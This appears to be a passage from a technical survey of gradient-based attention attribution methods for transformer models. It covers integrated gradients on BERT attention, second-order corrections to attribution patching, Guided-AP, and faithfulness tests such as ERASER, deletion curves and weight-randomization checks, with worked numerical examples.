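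With several inputs, the individual attributions generally differ from the effects of removing each one. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is smaller along the whole path from baseline to input, so it gets an attribution of 1 and the second gets 0. Yet setting either number to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. A Shapley value would give each number ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

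### Scaling the attention matrix from zero

Hao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the attention weights of BERT. They take one layer at a time, multiply all its attention matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 20 steps. The score of a link is

$$\text{Attr}_{ij} = A_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{A_{ij}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{20}A\big)}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

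where $F$ is the probability of the correct label. With one step instead of 20, this becomes the attention-gradient score. With 20 steps for each of 12 layers, BERT needs 240 forward and backward passes, which took about a second for a text of 128 tokens.

A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so the averaging corrects only for nonlinearities that come after the head. Suppose the target is the saturating function above, applied to the sum of two links' contributions, 1.5 from the first and 0.5 from the second.

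| | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-gradient score | 0 | 0 |
| Score averaged over the path | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Drop in target from cutting only this link | 0.5 | 0 |

The averaged scores sum to 1, which is how far the target drops when both links are cut. This is better than two scores of zero, but neither score matches the effect of cutting that link alone, because scaling the whole matrix divides the layer's joint effect among its links. Scaling only one link's weight and leaving the others at their actual values gives the correct effects of 0.5 and 0, but so does a single forward pass with that link cut.

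### Results on BERT

Hao and colleagues give an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. In the head they examined, the separator tokens drew much of the attention but received little attribution. Links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second scored highest. The plain attention-gradient score would probably be low for separators too, because their value vectors are short, so the example doesn't show that the 20 steps were necessary.

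Hao and colleagues also used the scores to prune attention heads. They defined a head's importance as its highest link score, averaged over 200 examples. With only 10% of the heads left, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared with about 40% with Michel and colleagues' first-order score. Guessing gives about 33%, and the full model reaches about 83%. When fewer heads were pruned, the two methods performed similarly.

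However, the comparison changes three things at once. Hao and colleagues average over a path, use the probability instead of the loss as the target, and take the maximum over links, whereas Michel and colleagues add up all the links, which lets them cancel. Any of these changes could explain the gain.

In another test, they kept only the highest-scoring heads in each layer and reported nearly 97% accuracy, which is higher than the unpruned model's accuracy on any class in their four datasets. They computed these scores for the correct label, so the choice of heads probably revealed part of the answer.

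To show how information moves through the layers, they build an attribution tree:

1. In each layer, add up the link scores over all heads and keep the links that exceed 40% of the layer's highest total.
2. Start the tree with the token whose links from other tokens have the highest total score over all layers.
3. Go down from the second-to-last layer to the first, adding a link if its reading token is already in the tree and its source token is not.
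4. Connect every token in the tree to the special token from which BERT makes its classification.

For a positive film review, the tree gathers the first half of the sentence at "has" and the second half at "spirit", and both lead to "matched". The procedure never multiplies scores from different layers, so it avoids the double counting in Chefer's rule. But each token joins the tree only once, so the tree can't show a second route by which that token affects the prediction.

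Hao and colleagues also searched the highest-scoring links for words that mislead the model. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, inserting "with" and "math" into the second sentence lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 0.8%. They compared this only with unchanged text, so it is unclear whether words chosen another way would lower accuracy as much.

### Choosing a starting point

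The model never produces an all-zero attention matrix, because softmax makes every row sum to 1. On Hao and colleagues' path, the rows sum to $\alpha$, so only the last of the 20 steps is a state the model can reach. At the first step, the heads supply 5% of their normal output, and the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. Gradients from such states count as much in the average as the gradient at the actual attention weights.

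Sundararajan and colleagues face a similar problem with text, where an all-zero embedding is not a valid input. They defend using it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument doesn't carry over to attention, because every head must attend to something. The closest a head can get to attending to nothing is to put all its attention on a sink with a very short value vector. For many heads, that would be a more natural baseline than zero.

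Another option is to scale the attention scores before softmax, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does. The path then starts with equal attention to all readable positions, and every row sums to 1 throughout. The paper uses this path to divide a single attention weight among the earlier components that contributed to it. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.99. That token's score before softmax is 4.6 higher than the other's. Multiplying this difference by the slope at the end of the path gives only 0.05, because the softmax is saturated. Integrating along the path gives 0.49, which is the full increase from a weight of 0.5.

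The choice of baseline can also force a score to zero. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients within single layers, tries the reading position's own input vector as the baseline. A position's link to itself then gets no attribution because nothing changes along the path, so the method has to fill in a value based on the results for a zero baseline.

*EAP-GP* (2025) changes the path instead, adjusting its direction at each step to avoid regions where the gradient is close to zero. This improved the circuits it found, but using more than five steps made them worse, possibly because the gradients become unstable near the end of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always gives interchangeable inputs the same attribution, so a curved path loses that guarantee.

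In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They recommend that studies report the baseline and path along with the scores.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang stay at the starting point and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to an activation, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to that activation. The error of attribution patching is then

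$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where the remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the change. The first term needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which a program can compute without ever building $H$:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g$, keeping a record of the computation.
2. Multiply $g$ by $\delta$ to get a single number, and run a second backward pass from that number. Its gradient is $H\delta$.
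3. Take the dot product with $\delta$, halve it and add it to the first-order estimate.

For the earlier token with a probability of 49% whose logit rises by 3, the gradient predicts a drop in loss of 1.53, but the actual drop is 0.66. The second derivative is 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.25, so the correction is ½ × 0.25 × 3² = 1.12, and the new estimate is a drop of 0.41. This reduces the error from 0.87 to 0.26.

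For larger changes, the correction can make the estimate worse, because it grows with the square of the change. If the logit rises by 8, the loss falls by 0.71. The gradient alone gives a fall of 4.08, while the corrected estimate is a rise of 3.92, which is further off and has the wrong sign.

The remedy is to split the change into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and a new correction at the start of each:

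$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\,g(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

The bound on the remaining error falls with the square of $K$. In the example with an increase of 3, three steps give an estimated drop of 0.63, close to the actual 0.66.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. "Names" means prompts like the Mary-and-John one, and "facts" means factual-recall prompts.

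| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not tested |
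| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not tested |

Five steps remove most of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step more than doubles the error, while five steps bring it slightly below the original. On factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error.

The remaining errors are odd because Zhang and Wang integrate along each head's own path with everything else unchanged, so with enough steps the result must equal the head's measured effect. Yet 35 integration steps still left an error of 18.5% on names in Pythia-410M, and integrated gradients and the five-step correction both left about 41% in Gemma-2-2B. The estimates and measurements may not refer to quite the same intervention, since two such different methods would be unlikely to have almost the same error if the cause were too few steps.

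### Predicting which estimates are wrong

The size of the correction relative to the estimate indicates how far to trust the estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, in which high values are a warning:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

For the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, the original estimate was 0.174. The corrected estimate was 0.404, and the measured effect was 0.765. The score, which is the correction divided by the original estimate, was therefore 0.230/0.174, or 1.32. The correction moved the head up to 12th place.

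In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had errors that large, so a high score is mainly a reason to check the estimate. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had large errors, compared with only 3% of the unflagged ones, which makes a low score good evidence that an estimate is sound.

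The score contains the same term as the correction, so computing one also gives the other. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute, but the 28% apparently excludes scoring all the components first. The score is more useful for choosing which components to evaluate with several steps or measure directly.

Zhang and Wang also argue that curvature at the patched component itself does not predict the error. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the activation function with that of the whole network. The network's was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%.

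The comparison is less conclusive than it seems. By the chain rule, the activation function's second derivative affects the target only after being multiplied by the gradient of everything downstream, and the local correction as written omits that factor. Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches to neurons before the activation function and 4% for patches after it, even though the later layers are the same in both cases.

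Attention weights resemble neurons after the activation function because the head's output is linear in them, so all the curvature that affects an attention-gradient score comes from later in the network. Whole heads also feed linearly into the residual stream. Their median error was 4% to 7% in four models, and the one-step correction lowered it to about 1%. The estimate is therefore far more accurate for the typical head than for the five most important ones.

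### Single effects and joint effects

GIM, which modifies the backward pass to counter self-repair, also performs differently on typical and important heads. In a comparison on Pythia-410M, it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, it raised the error on factual recall from 68.7% to 75.1%. For names in GPT-2, it also reduced the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 88% to 75%.

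Edin and colleagues tested GIM by removing many high-scoring tokens together, so a method does better on their test if it gives high scores to components that can replace each other. Such scores lower a method's result on Zhang and Wang's test, which compares each score with the effect of patching that component alone. The better method depends on whether the researcher wants to predict the effects of single interventions or find everything that supports a prediction.

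### What the corrections cost

Attribution patching needs one backward pass for all components. To isolate each component's effect, the one-step correction takes two backward passes per component, while the five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients each take ten. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two ten-pass methods on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction did better on the other two. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten-step integrated gradients would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head directly would take only 1,024 forward passes and give the exact answer.

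Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes one Hessian-vector product for all components together. But a component's entry in that product also includes its interactions with all the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B while developing Guided-AP, a later correction. Across 1,152 heads, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times its own curvature. A shared product therefore can't reliably correct the estimate for a single head.

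Guided-AP avoids second derivatives. On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues make 256 exact measurements per layer. They first measure 64 components spread evenly over the range of estimates, then add the median error of this sample to the estimate for every component that remains unmeasured. They use the other 192 measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the overall error on two of three tasks.

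The comparison used layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. The second-order and integrated-gradient corrections covered only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Errors are percentages of the total measured effect, and times are in seconds per layer.

| Method | Names: error | Names: time | Facts: error | Facts: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.3 |
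| One-step correction | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.76 | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31 | 169.2 | 1.76 | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31 | 147.1 | 1.76 | 146.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because the program batched the measurements but ran the products one at a time.

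Guided-AP can also learn each component's usual error from earlier prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error in estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any measurements on the new prompts. But on names, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, since they had mainly measured components with large estimates.

Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each of the 15,120 attention links on a 14-token prompt would take more computation than cutting each link and rerunning GPT-2 small, so direct measurement is preferable to second-order correction. Neither is practical on long prompts, where a small sample of exact cuts could instead be used to correct the other scores, as in Guided-AP. But the leading error of a link's score grows with the square of its attention weight, and most weights in a long prompt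 are tiny. Adding the same number to every score would assign an effect to links that carry almost nothing, so the correction would have to be estimated separately for each group of links with similar weights.

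## Do the scores explain the model? Tests of faithfulness

A score that exactly predicts the effect of cutting a link may still not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers first debated this problem with raw attention weights, and many of the tests they now use on gradient-based scores resemble those from that debate.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating attention weights as explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients and the effect of leaving out a word, and changing the weights should change the prediction. In their experiments on several language tasks, neither condition held reliably.

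Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly to the second test because Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights but not the rest of the trained model, and a model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

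For example, suppose a head takes a weighted average of the values 1, 1 and 0. The weights (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) both give an output of 0.8. If the output is the target, the attention-gradient scores are (0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0). Each set of scores correctly describes the head that produced it, even though a head with different weights could have given the same output.

The first test also has a weakness, because if attention and gradients disagree, either could be wrong. Neely and colleagues (2021) therefore argued against judging explanations by whether they agree with each other, unless the correct explanation is known.

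Serrano and Smith (2019) used a more direct test, setting attention weights to zero and measuring the effect. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), the weights predicted the effect to some degree, but gradients predicted it better. This favors using gradients, though it doesn't show that the product of weight and gradient explains the model's reasoning.

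### What the gradient adds in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the difference mathematically for a text classifier with a single attention layer and no MLPs or residual connections. A special classification token attends to all the words, and a final linear layer turns the result into a number $f$, whose sign decides the class.

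For a single head, write $\alpha_t$ for the attention weight on word $t$, $v_t$ for its value vector and $w$ for the weights of the final layer. Then $f = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, and the gradient with respect to the word's embedding $e_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\left[W_V^{\top}w + \frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,W_K^{\top}q\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

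The first term describes how changing the word alters what the head carries, and the second describes how that change alters the word's key and therefore how much attention the word receives.

The theorem concerns gradients with respect to embeddings, but it also shows where the attention-gradient score fits in. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $G_t = w \cdot v_t$. Taking the dot product of the formula with $e_t$ gives

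$$e_t\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t G_t + s_t\,\alpha_t\,(G_t-\bar G)$$

where $s_t$ is the attention score before softmax and $\bar G$ is the average gradient, weighted by attention. The first term is the attention-gradient score. In this model, gradient × input therefore equals the attention-gradient score plus an estimate of the word's effect on where the head attends. With a weight of 0.3, a gradient of −2, an average gradient of −0.5 and $s_t = 2$, the two terms are −0.6 and −0.9.

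Lopardo and colleagues also analyzed LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long documents in which no word repeats, a word's LIME coefficient is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,w\cdot v_t - \alpha'_t\,w\cdot v'_t\right)$$

where the primes mark the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. So LIME roughly compares the word's attention-gradient score with the placeholder's. A word that receives heavy attention gets little credit if the final layer ignores its value vector, or if the placeholder would have contributed the same amount.

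Attention weights are never negative, and alone they miss both of these possibilities. In one movie review, average attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. But the decomposition is this clean only in a one-layer model, because in a deeper model other layers also process the word before and after the head does.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

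With no correct explanation to compare against, researchers usually test attributions by changing the input. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced two widely used measures in *ERASER*. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the words an explanation marks as important and $y$ the model's original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid r)$$

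Comprehensiveness is how much the answer's probability falls when the marked words are removed. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so a low score means they are enough to produce the answer. For example, if the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the marked words and 0.80 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10.

The two measures can disagree for good reason. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", either word may be enough for a positive classification. An explanation that marks only "excellent" then has good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness.

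A larger problem, as with any token ablation, is that deleting words makes the input unnatural. Zhao and Shan (2024) tried to soften the intervention by keeping or deleting each word at random. They scaled each word's attribution score $s_i$ to between 0 and 1, then used it as the probability of keeping the word's embedding in the sufficiency test and of deleting it in the comprehensiveness test. They replaced deleted embeddings with vectors of zeros.

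They compare the next-token probabilities before and after using the Hellinger distance $H$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Write $P$ for the original probabilities and $P_0$ for those with every embedding deleted:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{H(P,P_{\text{kept}})}{H(P,P_0)}\right), \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P,P_{\text{removed}})}{H(P,P_0)}$$

Higher results are better on both tests, but a map that gives every word a score of 0.9 would do well on both without identifying any important words. The test that rewards keeping words would keep 90% of them, and the test that rewards deleting words would delete 90%.

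*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found this bias in practice. On IMDb movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the test kept an average of 80 words when it used random scores, compared with about 20 for three common gradient methods. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while none of the gradient methods exceeded 0.089. With Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, the test kept 62 words and the Soft-NS was 0.138.

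To correct for this, the paper raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$. For example, if $\pi = 0.60$, then $\alpha = ½$ turns scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, into 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.60. The paper repeats the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

### Gradient weighting on text

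On the corrected version of Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM had the highest average score over five datasets for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It scored 0.919 against the runner-up's 0.887 for one model, and 0.520 against 0.517 for the other.

The larger margin comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 there, while most scores on the other four datasets were below 0.8. Values above 1 are possible because deleting some words can change the output more than deleting all of them. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.549, behind raw attention at 0.567.

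Random scores also did surprisingly well. For the model with the larger margin, they averaged 0.779, compared with 0.768 for raw attention. For the other model, they averaged 0.499, slightly ahead of gradient × input at 0.493. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Because the test barely separates attention or gradients from random numbers, it is weak evidence for any ranking among them.

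The comparison also favored Grad-ELLM because its developers tuned the number of layers it combines for each dataset and model, but used default settings for most of the other methods.

A separate test in the same paper is more informative about attention-gradient scores because it includes a version of Grad-ELLM with the original softmax weights. This version is essentially the positive part of the attention-gradient scores for links into the final position. The test removes words (deletion) or restores them (insertion) in order of importance, 5% at a time, and records how often the model's predicted class differs from the original. High values are better for deletion and low values for insertion. The table gives averages over IMDb, BoolQ and SST-2.

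| Method | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.142 |

Attention × gradient clearly beats random scores, but it beats raw attention in only one of the four columns. On Mistral, raw attention is better at both deletion and insertion. Gradient × input is the best of the four methods at insertion, mainly because of BoolQ, where it scored 0.101 on Llama, compared with 0.176 for attention × gradient.

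One possible reason is that answering a question about a passage requires links between earlier tokens, which gradient × input includes but Grad-ELLM leaves out.

*Jacobian Scopes* tests gradients without attention weights. It measures how strongly a small change to an input embedding could shift the model's final hidden state in a chosen direction. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of that hidden state with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a direction $v$, the token's influence is the length of $v^{\top}J_t$. One backward pass is enough to compute this for all tokens.

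If $v$ is a word's unembedding vector, the method explains that word's logit. A variant called Fisher Scope instead uses the direction in which changing the final hidden state most changes the whole probability distribution. It finds this direction from the curvature of the KL divergence, because the gradient is zero at the unmodified model. The curvature with respect to the final hidden state has a simple formula, so the method doesn't need to compute second derivatives through the network.

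The evaluation tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on LAMBADA, a word-prediction dataset, and on German-to-English translation. It replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and averaged the change in the correct token's log-probability. In 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the best Jacobian Scope significantly beat the better of gradient × input and integrated gradients.

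The differences were usually small. On LAMBADA with Llama-3.2-1B, Fisher Scope lowered the log-probability by 1.32, gradient × input by 1.28 and random deletion by 0.26. Fisher Scope did significantly worse than another method only on translation with Gemma-3-4B, where integrated gradients lowered the log-probability by 1.34 and Fisher Scope by 1.20. The evaluation didn't include attention × gradient, but it shows that ordinary input gradients, which need no attention matrices, are a strong baseline that studies of attention-gradient scores should include.

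### Gradient weighting on images

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct comparison. It explains each word a vision-language model generates with a heat map of the image. The method computes the gradient of the word's logit at a given layer with respect to the attention weights, but doesn't multiply the gradient by those weights. It gives more influence to heads whose largest gradient for an image token exceeds their largest gradient for a text token.

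One test uses the maps to find the most important parts of 5,000 ImageNet images, then replaces those parts with the average color. The score is the area under the curve of the model's normalized perplexity on the correct answer as the share of replaced pixels rises from 0 to 90%. A higher score indicates a more faithful map.

| Model | Attention | Attention × gradient | DEX-AR |
|---|---|---|---|
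| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| BakLLaVA | 11.47 | 12.60 | 18.10 |
| Florence-2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| PaliGemma | 1.71 | 1.74 | 2.71 |

Attention × gradient improved on raw attention in three models, but only slightly in two of them. The Florence-2 results are hard to interpret. If deletions had no effect, normalized perplexity would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. All the measured areas are below 0.9, so deleting the pixels ranked as important made the model more confident in the correct answer on average.

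The same problem affects VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images. For LLaVA-1.5, all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93. For PaliGemma, attention × gradient scored 0.96 and DEX-AR scored 0.95, a difference too small to matter.

Wahba and colleagues ran a larger comparison while testing WISH, which selects heads using the rescaled attention-gradient estimate. They compared the methods on six models and four datasets, using one test that deletes important pixels and another that restores them to a blurred image. Attention × gradient beat raw attention in 36 of the 48 results, tied in 7 and lost in 5. Gradient weighting therefore usually helps on images, although many of the gains were only a few hundredths.

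DEX-AR did worse here than in its own paper. It beat attention × gradient in 26 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in 21. For LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, attention × gradient was worse than raw attention at deletion in the first paper but better in the second, at 0.71 against 0.67. The two papers' scores are on different scales, but that alone shouldn't reverse the order, so implementation details may matter as much as the choice of method.

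WISH beat attention × gradient in 44 of the 48 comparisons. It selects attention heads, draws a map from their positive gradients alone, and smooths the map. Selecting heads made a large difference. On the PASCAL VOC image dataset, the deletion score was 2.21 with the selected heads, 1.76 with all heads that had positive scores, and 1.05 with random heads. Removing the smoothing lowered the score from 2.21 to 2.03. Much of the advantage over plain attention × gradient may therefore come from selecting heads and smoothing the map.

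Both papers also measure how well the maps match the outlines of objects. This tests whether a map looks sensible to people, not whether it reflects the model. A model might recognize a boat partly from the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water.

WISH's experiments show that the heads that best match annotated objects can differ from those that most affect the model. Wahba and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their maps or attention matched the annotated objects, then blocked the top heads from attending to the image. This had at most 37% of the effect of blocking the heads WISH selected. Blocking the heads ranked highest by DEX-AR's weights had 69% of that effect on PASCAL VOC and 66% on COCO.

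### Learning the attribution from interventions

Another approach is to train an attribution method on measured effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with AT2, which keeps the attention weights but learns how far to trust each head. To score a passage in the prompt, it adds up the attention that the generated text pays to the passage in each head, multiplied by a learned coefficient:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

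To learn the coefficients, they hid random halves of the prompt and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, which took about 64,000 forward passes. The coefficients then stay fixed for all new prompts.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" evaluates AT2 with two tests. The first removes the five sources with the highest scores and measures the drop in the response's log-probability. The second, called the linear datamodeling score, repeatedly removes a random set of sources and measures the rank correlation between the probability of the response and the sum of the remaining sources' scores. A method can do well on the first test by finding a few important passages, but the second requires scores that also predict the effects of removing other combinations of sources.

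AT2 beat average attention and the size of the input gradient on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. It did about as well as a new linear model fitted to dozens or hundreds of ablations for each prompt. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as a forward pass.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test attention × gradient, so it is unclear whether a gradient computed for each prompt would beat a fixed coefficient. The gradient can adapt when a head's role changes from one prompt to the next. But the coefficient is trained on the effects of full removals, so it doesn't rely on a local slope.

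In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn scores for a model's heads, MLPs, neurons or the connections between them. In each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ and keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores. It replaces the rest with their values from a second prompt and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because $k$ varies, the method learns one ranking that works for both small and large circuits.

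The method is closely related to gradient attribution. Its first update is proportional to a mean-subtracted form of gradient × input, and the expected first update matches a similar form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores reflect interactions between components.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, it scored 5.6, while the next-best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains when only part of the network runs normally:

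$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{D(k)-D(0)}{D(\text{full})-D(0)}$$

Here $D(k)$ is the logit difference with the top $k$ components intact. The final score is the area under the $D(k)$ curve as the share of intact components rises to 100%.

Perfect preservation at every size would give a score of about 1. A score of 5.6 means the partial networks favor the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. This can happen if they leave out components that lower the correct logit, such as the Negative Name Movers. The result shows that the method is very good at finding components that promote an answer, but the partial networks don't reproduce the model's normal behavior.

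Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, and add another measure that checks how often a small circuit still prefers the correct answer. Their method still beat integrated gradients or came close behind it, depending on the type of component. Its rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mostly for MLPs, and much less for attention heads. That is mildly encouraging for gradient estimates of heads, but the benchmark doesn't test individual attention links.

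### Randomizing the weights

Deletion tests check whether a map predicts the effects of changes to the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. If a map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the randomized layers had learned.

When the upper layers had random weights, plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same. Multiplying gradients by the input often left the outline of the image visible because the image itself was one of the factors.

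The attention-gradient score has the same weakness. Randomizing the layers above a head changes its gradients but not its attention weights. If two links have weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and their gradients are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, the link with the larger weight will still have the larger absolute score 89% of the time. A map of absolute scores can therefore look much the same even if the gradients are random.

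Signed scores make the problem easier to detect, because random gradients scramble the signs. A good test would compare the scores from before and after randomization with each other and with a map of raw attention. If the two sets of scores resemble each other only because both resemble raw attention, the gradient isn't adding much.

Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that maps of meaningless noise easily pass the randomization test because they change every time. They also found that parts of a network with large activations tend to keep a large effect on the output after the layers above them are randomized, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. By the same reasoning, a link with a large attention weight may matter more in the randomized model, so some stability is acceptable.

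### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to changes near the actual input. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the actual input and its output at a baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties.

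An attribution from a complete method doesn't show whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. For example, the single-input functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual value of $x = 1$, so a complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 in each case. But at $x = 1$, $f$ has a slope of +1 and $g$ has a slope of −1.

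Gradient × input has the opposite problem. It gives 1 for the first function and −1 for the second, which correctly reflects the slopes. But setting $x$ to 0 lowers both functions by 1, so the score for the second function has the wrong sign as a measure of the effect of removing $x$.

The theorem applies to the kind of path-averaged score that Hao and colleagues use. It doesn't cover the plain attention-gradient score, because those scores don't generally add up to the difference between two outputs. A score that the theorem doesn't cover can still be inaccurate, as the second function shows.

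Arora and colleagues reply that Matryoshka Attribution escapes the theorem because it learns only a ranking. They argue more convincingly that it follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to optimize directly for the question a user wants answered. This helps only if the training objective matches that question. For example, a method trained to preserve a high logit difference may be poorly suited to finding components that lower it.

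### From influence to mechanism

Much of the confusion about these scores comes from mixing up claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a link has local influence, meaning that a slight change in its attention weight would change the loss. The gradient establishes this by definition. A researcher can check the code by changing one weight by 0.001, leaving the others alone, and rerunning the model. The result holds for that prompt and target, with the rest of the model in its current state.

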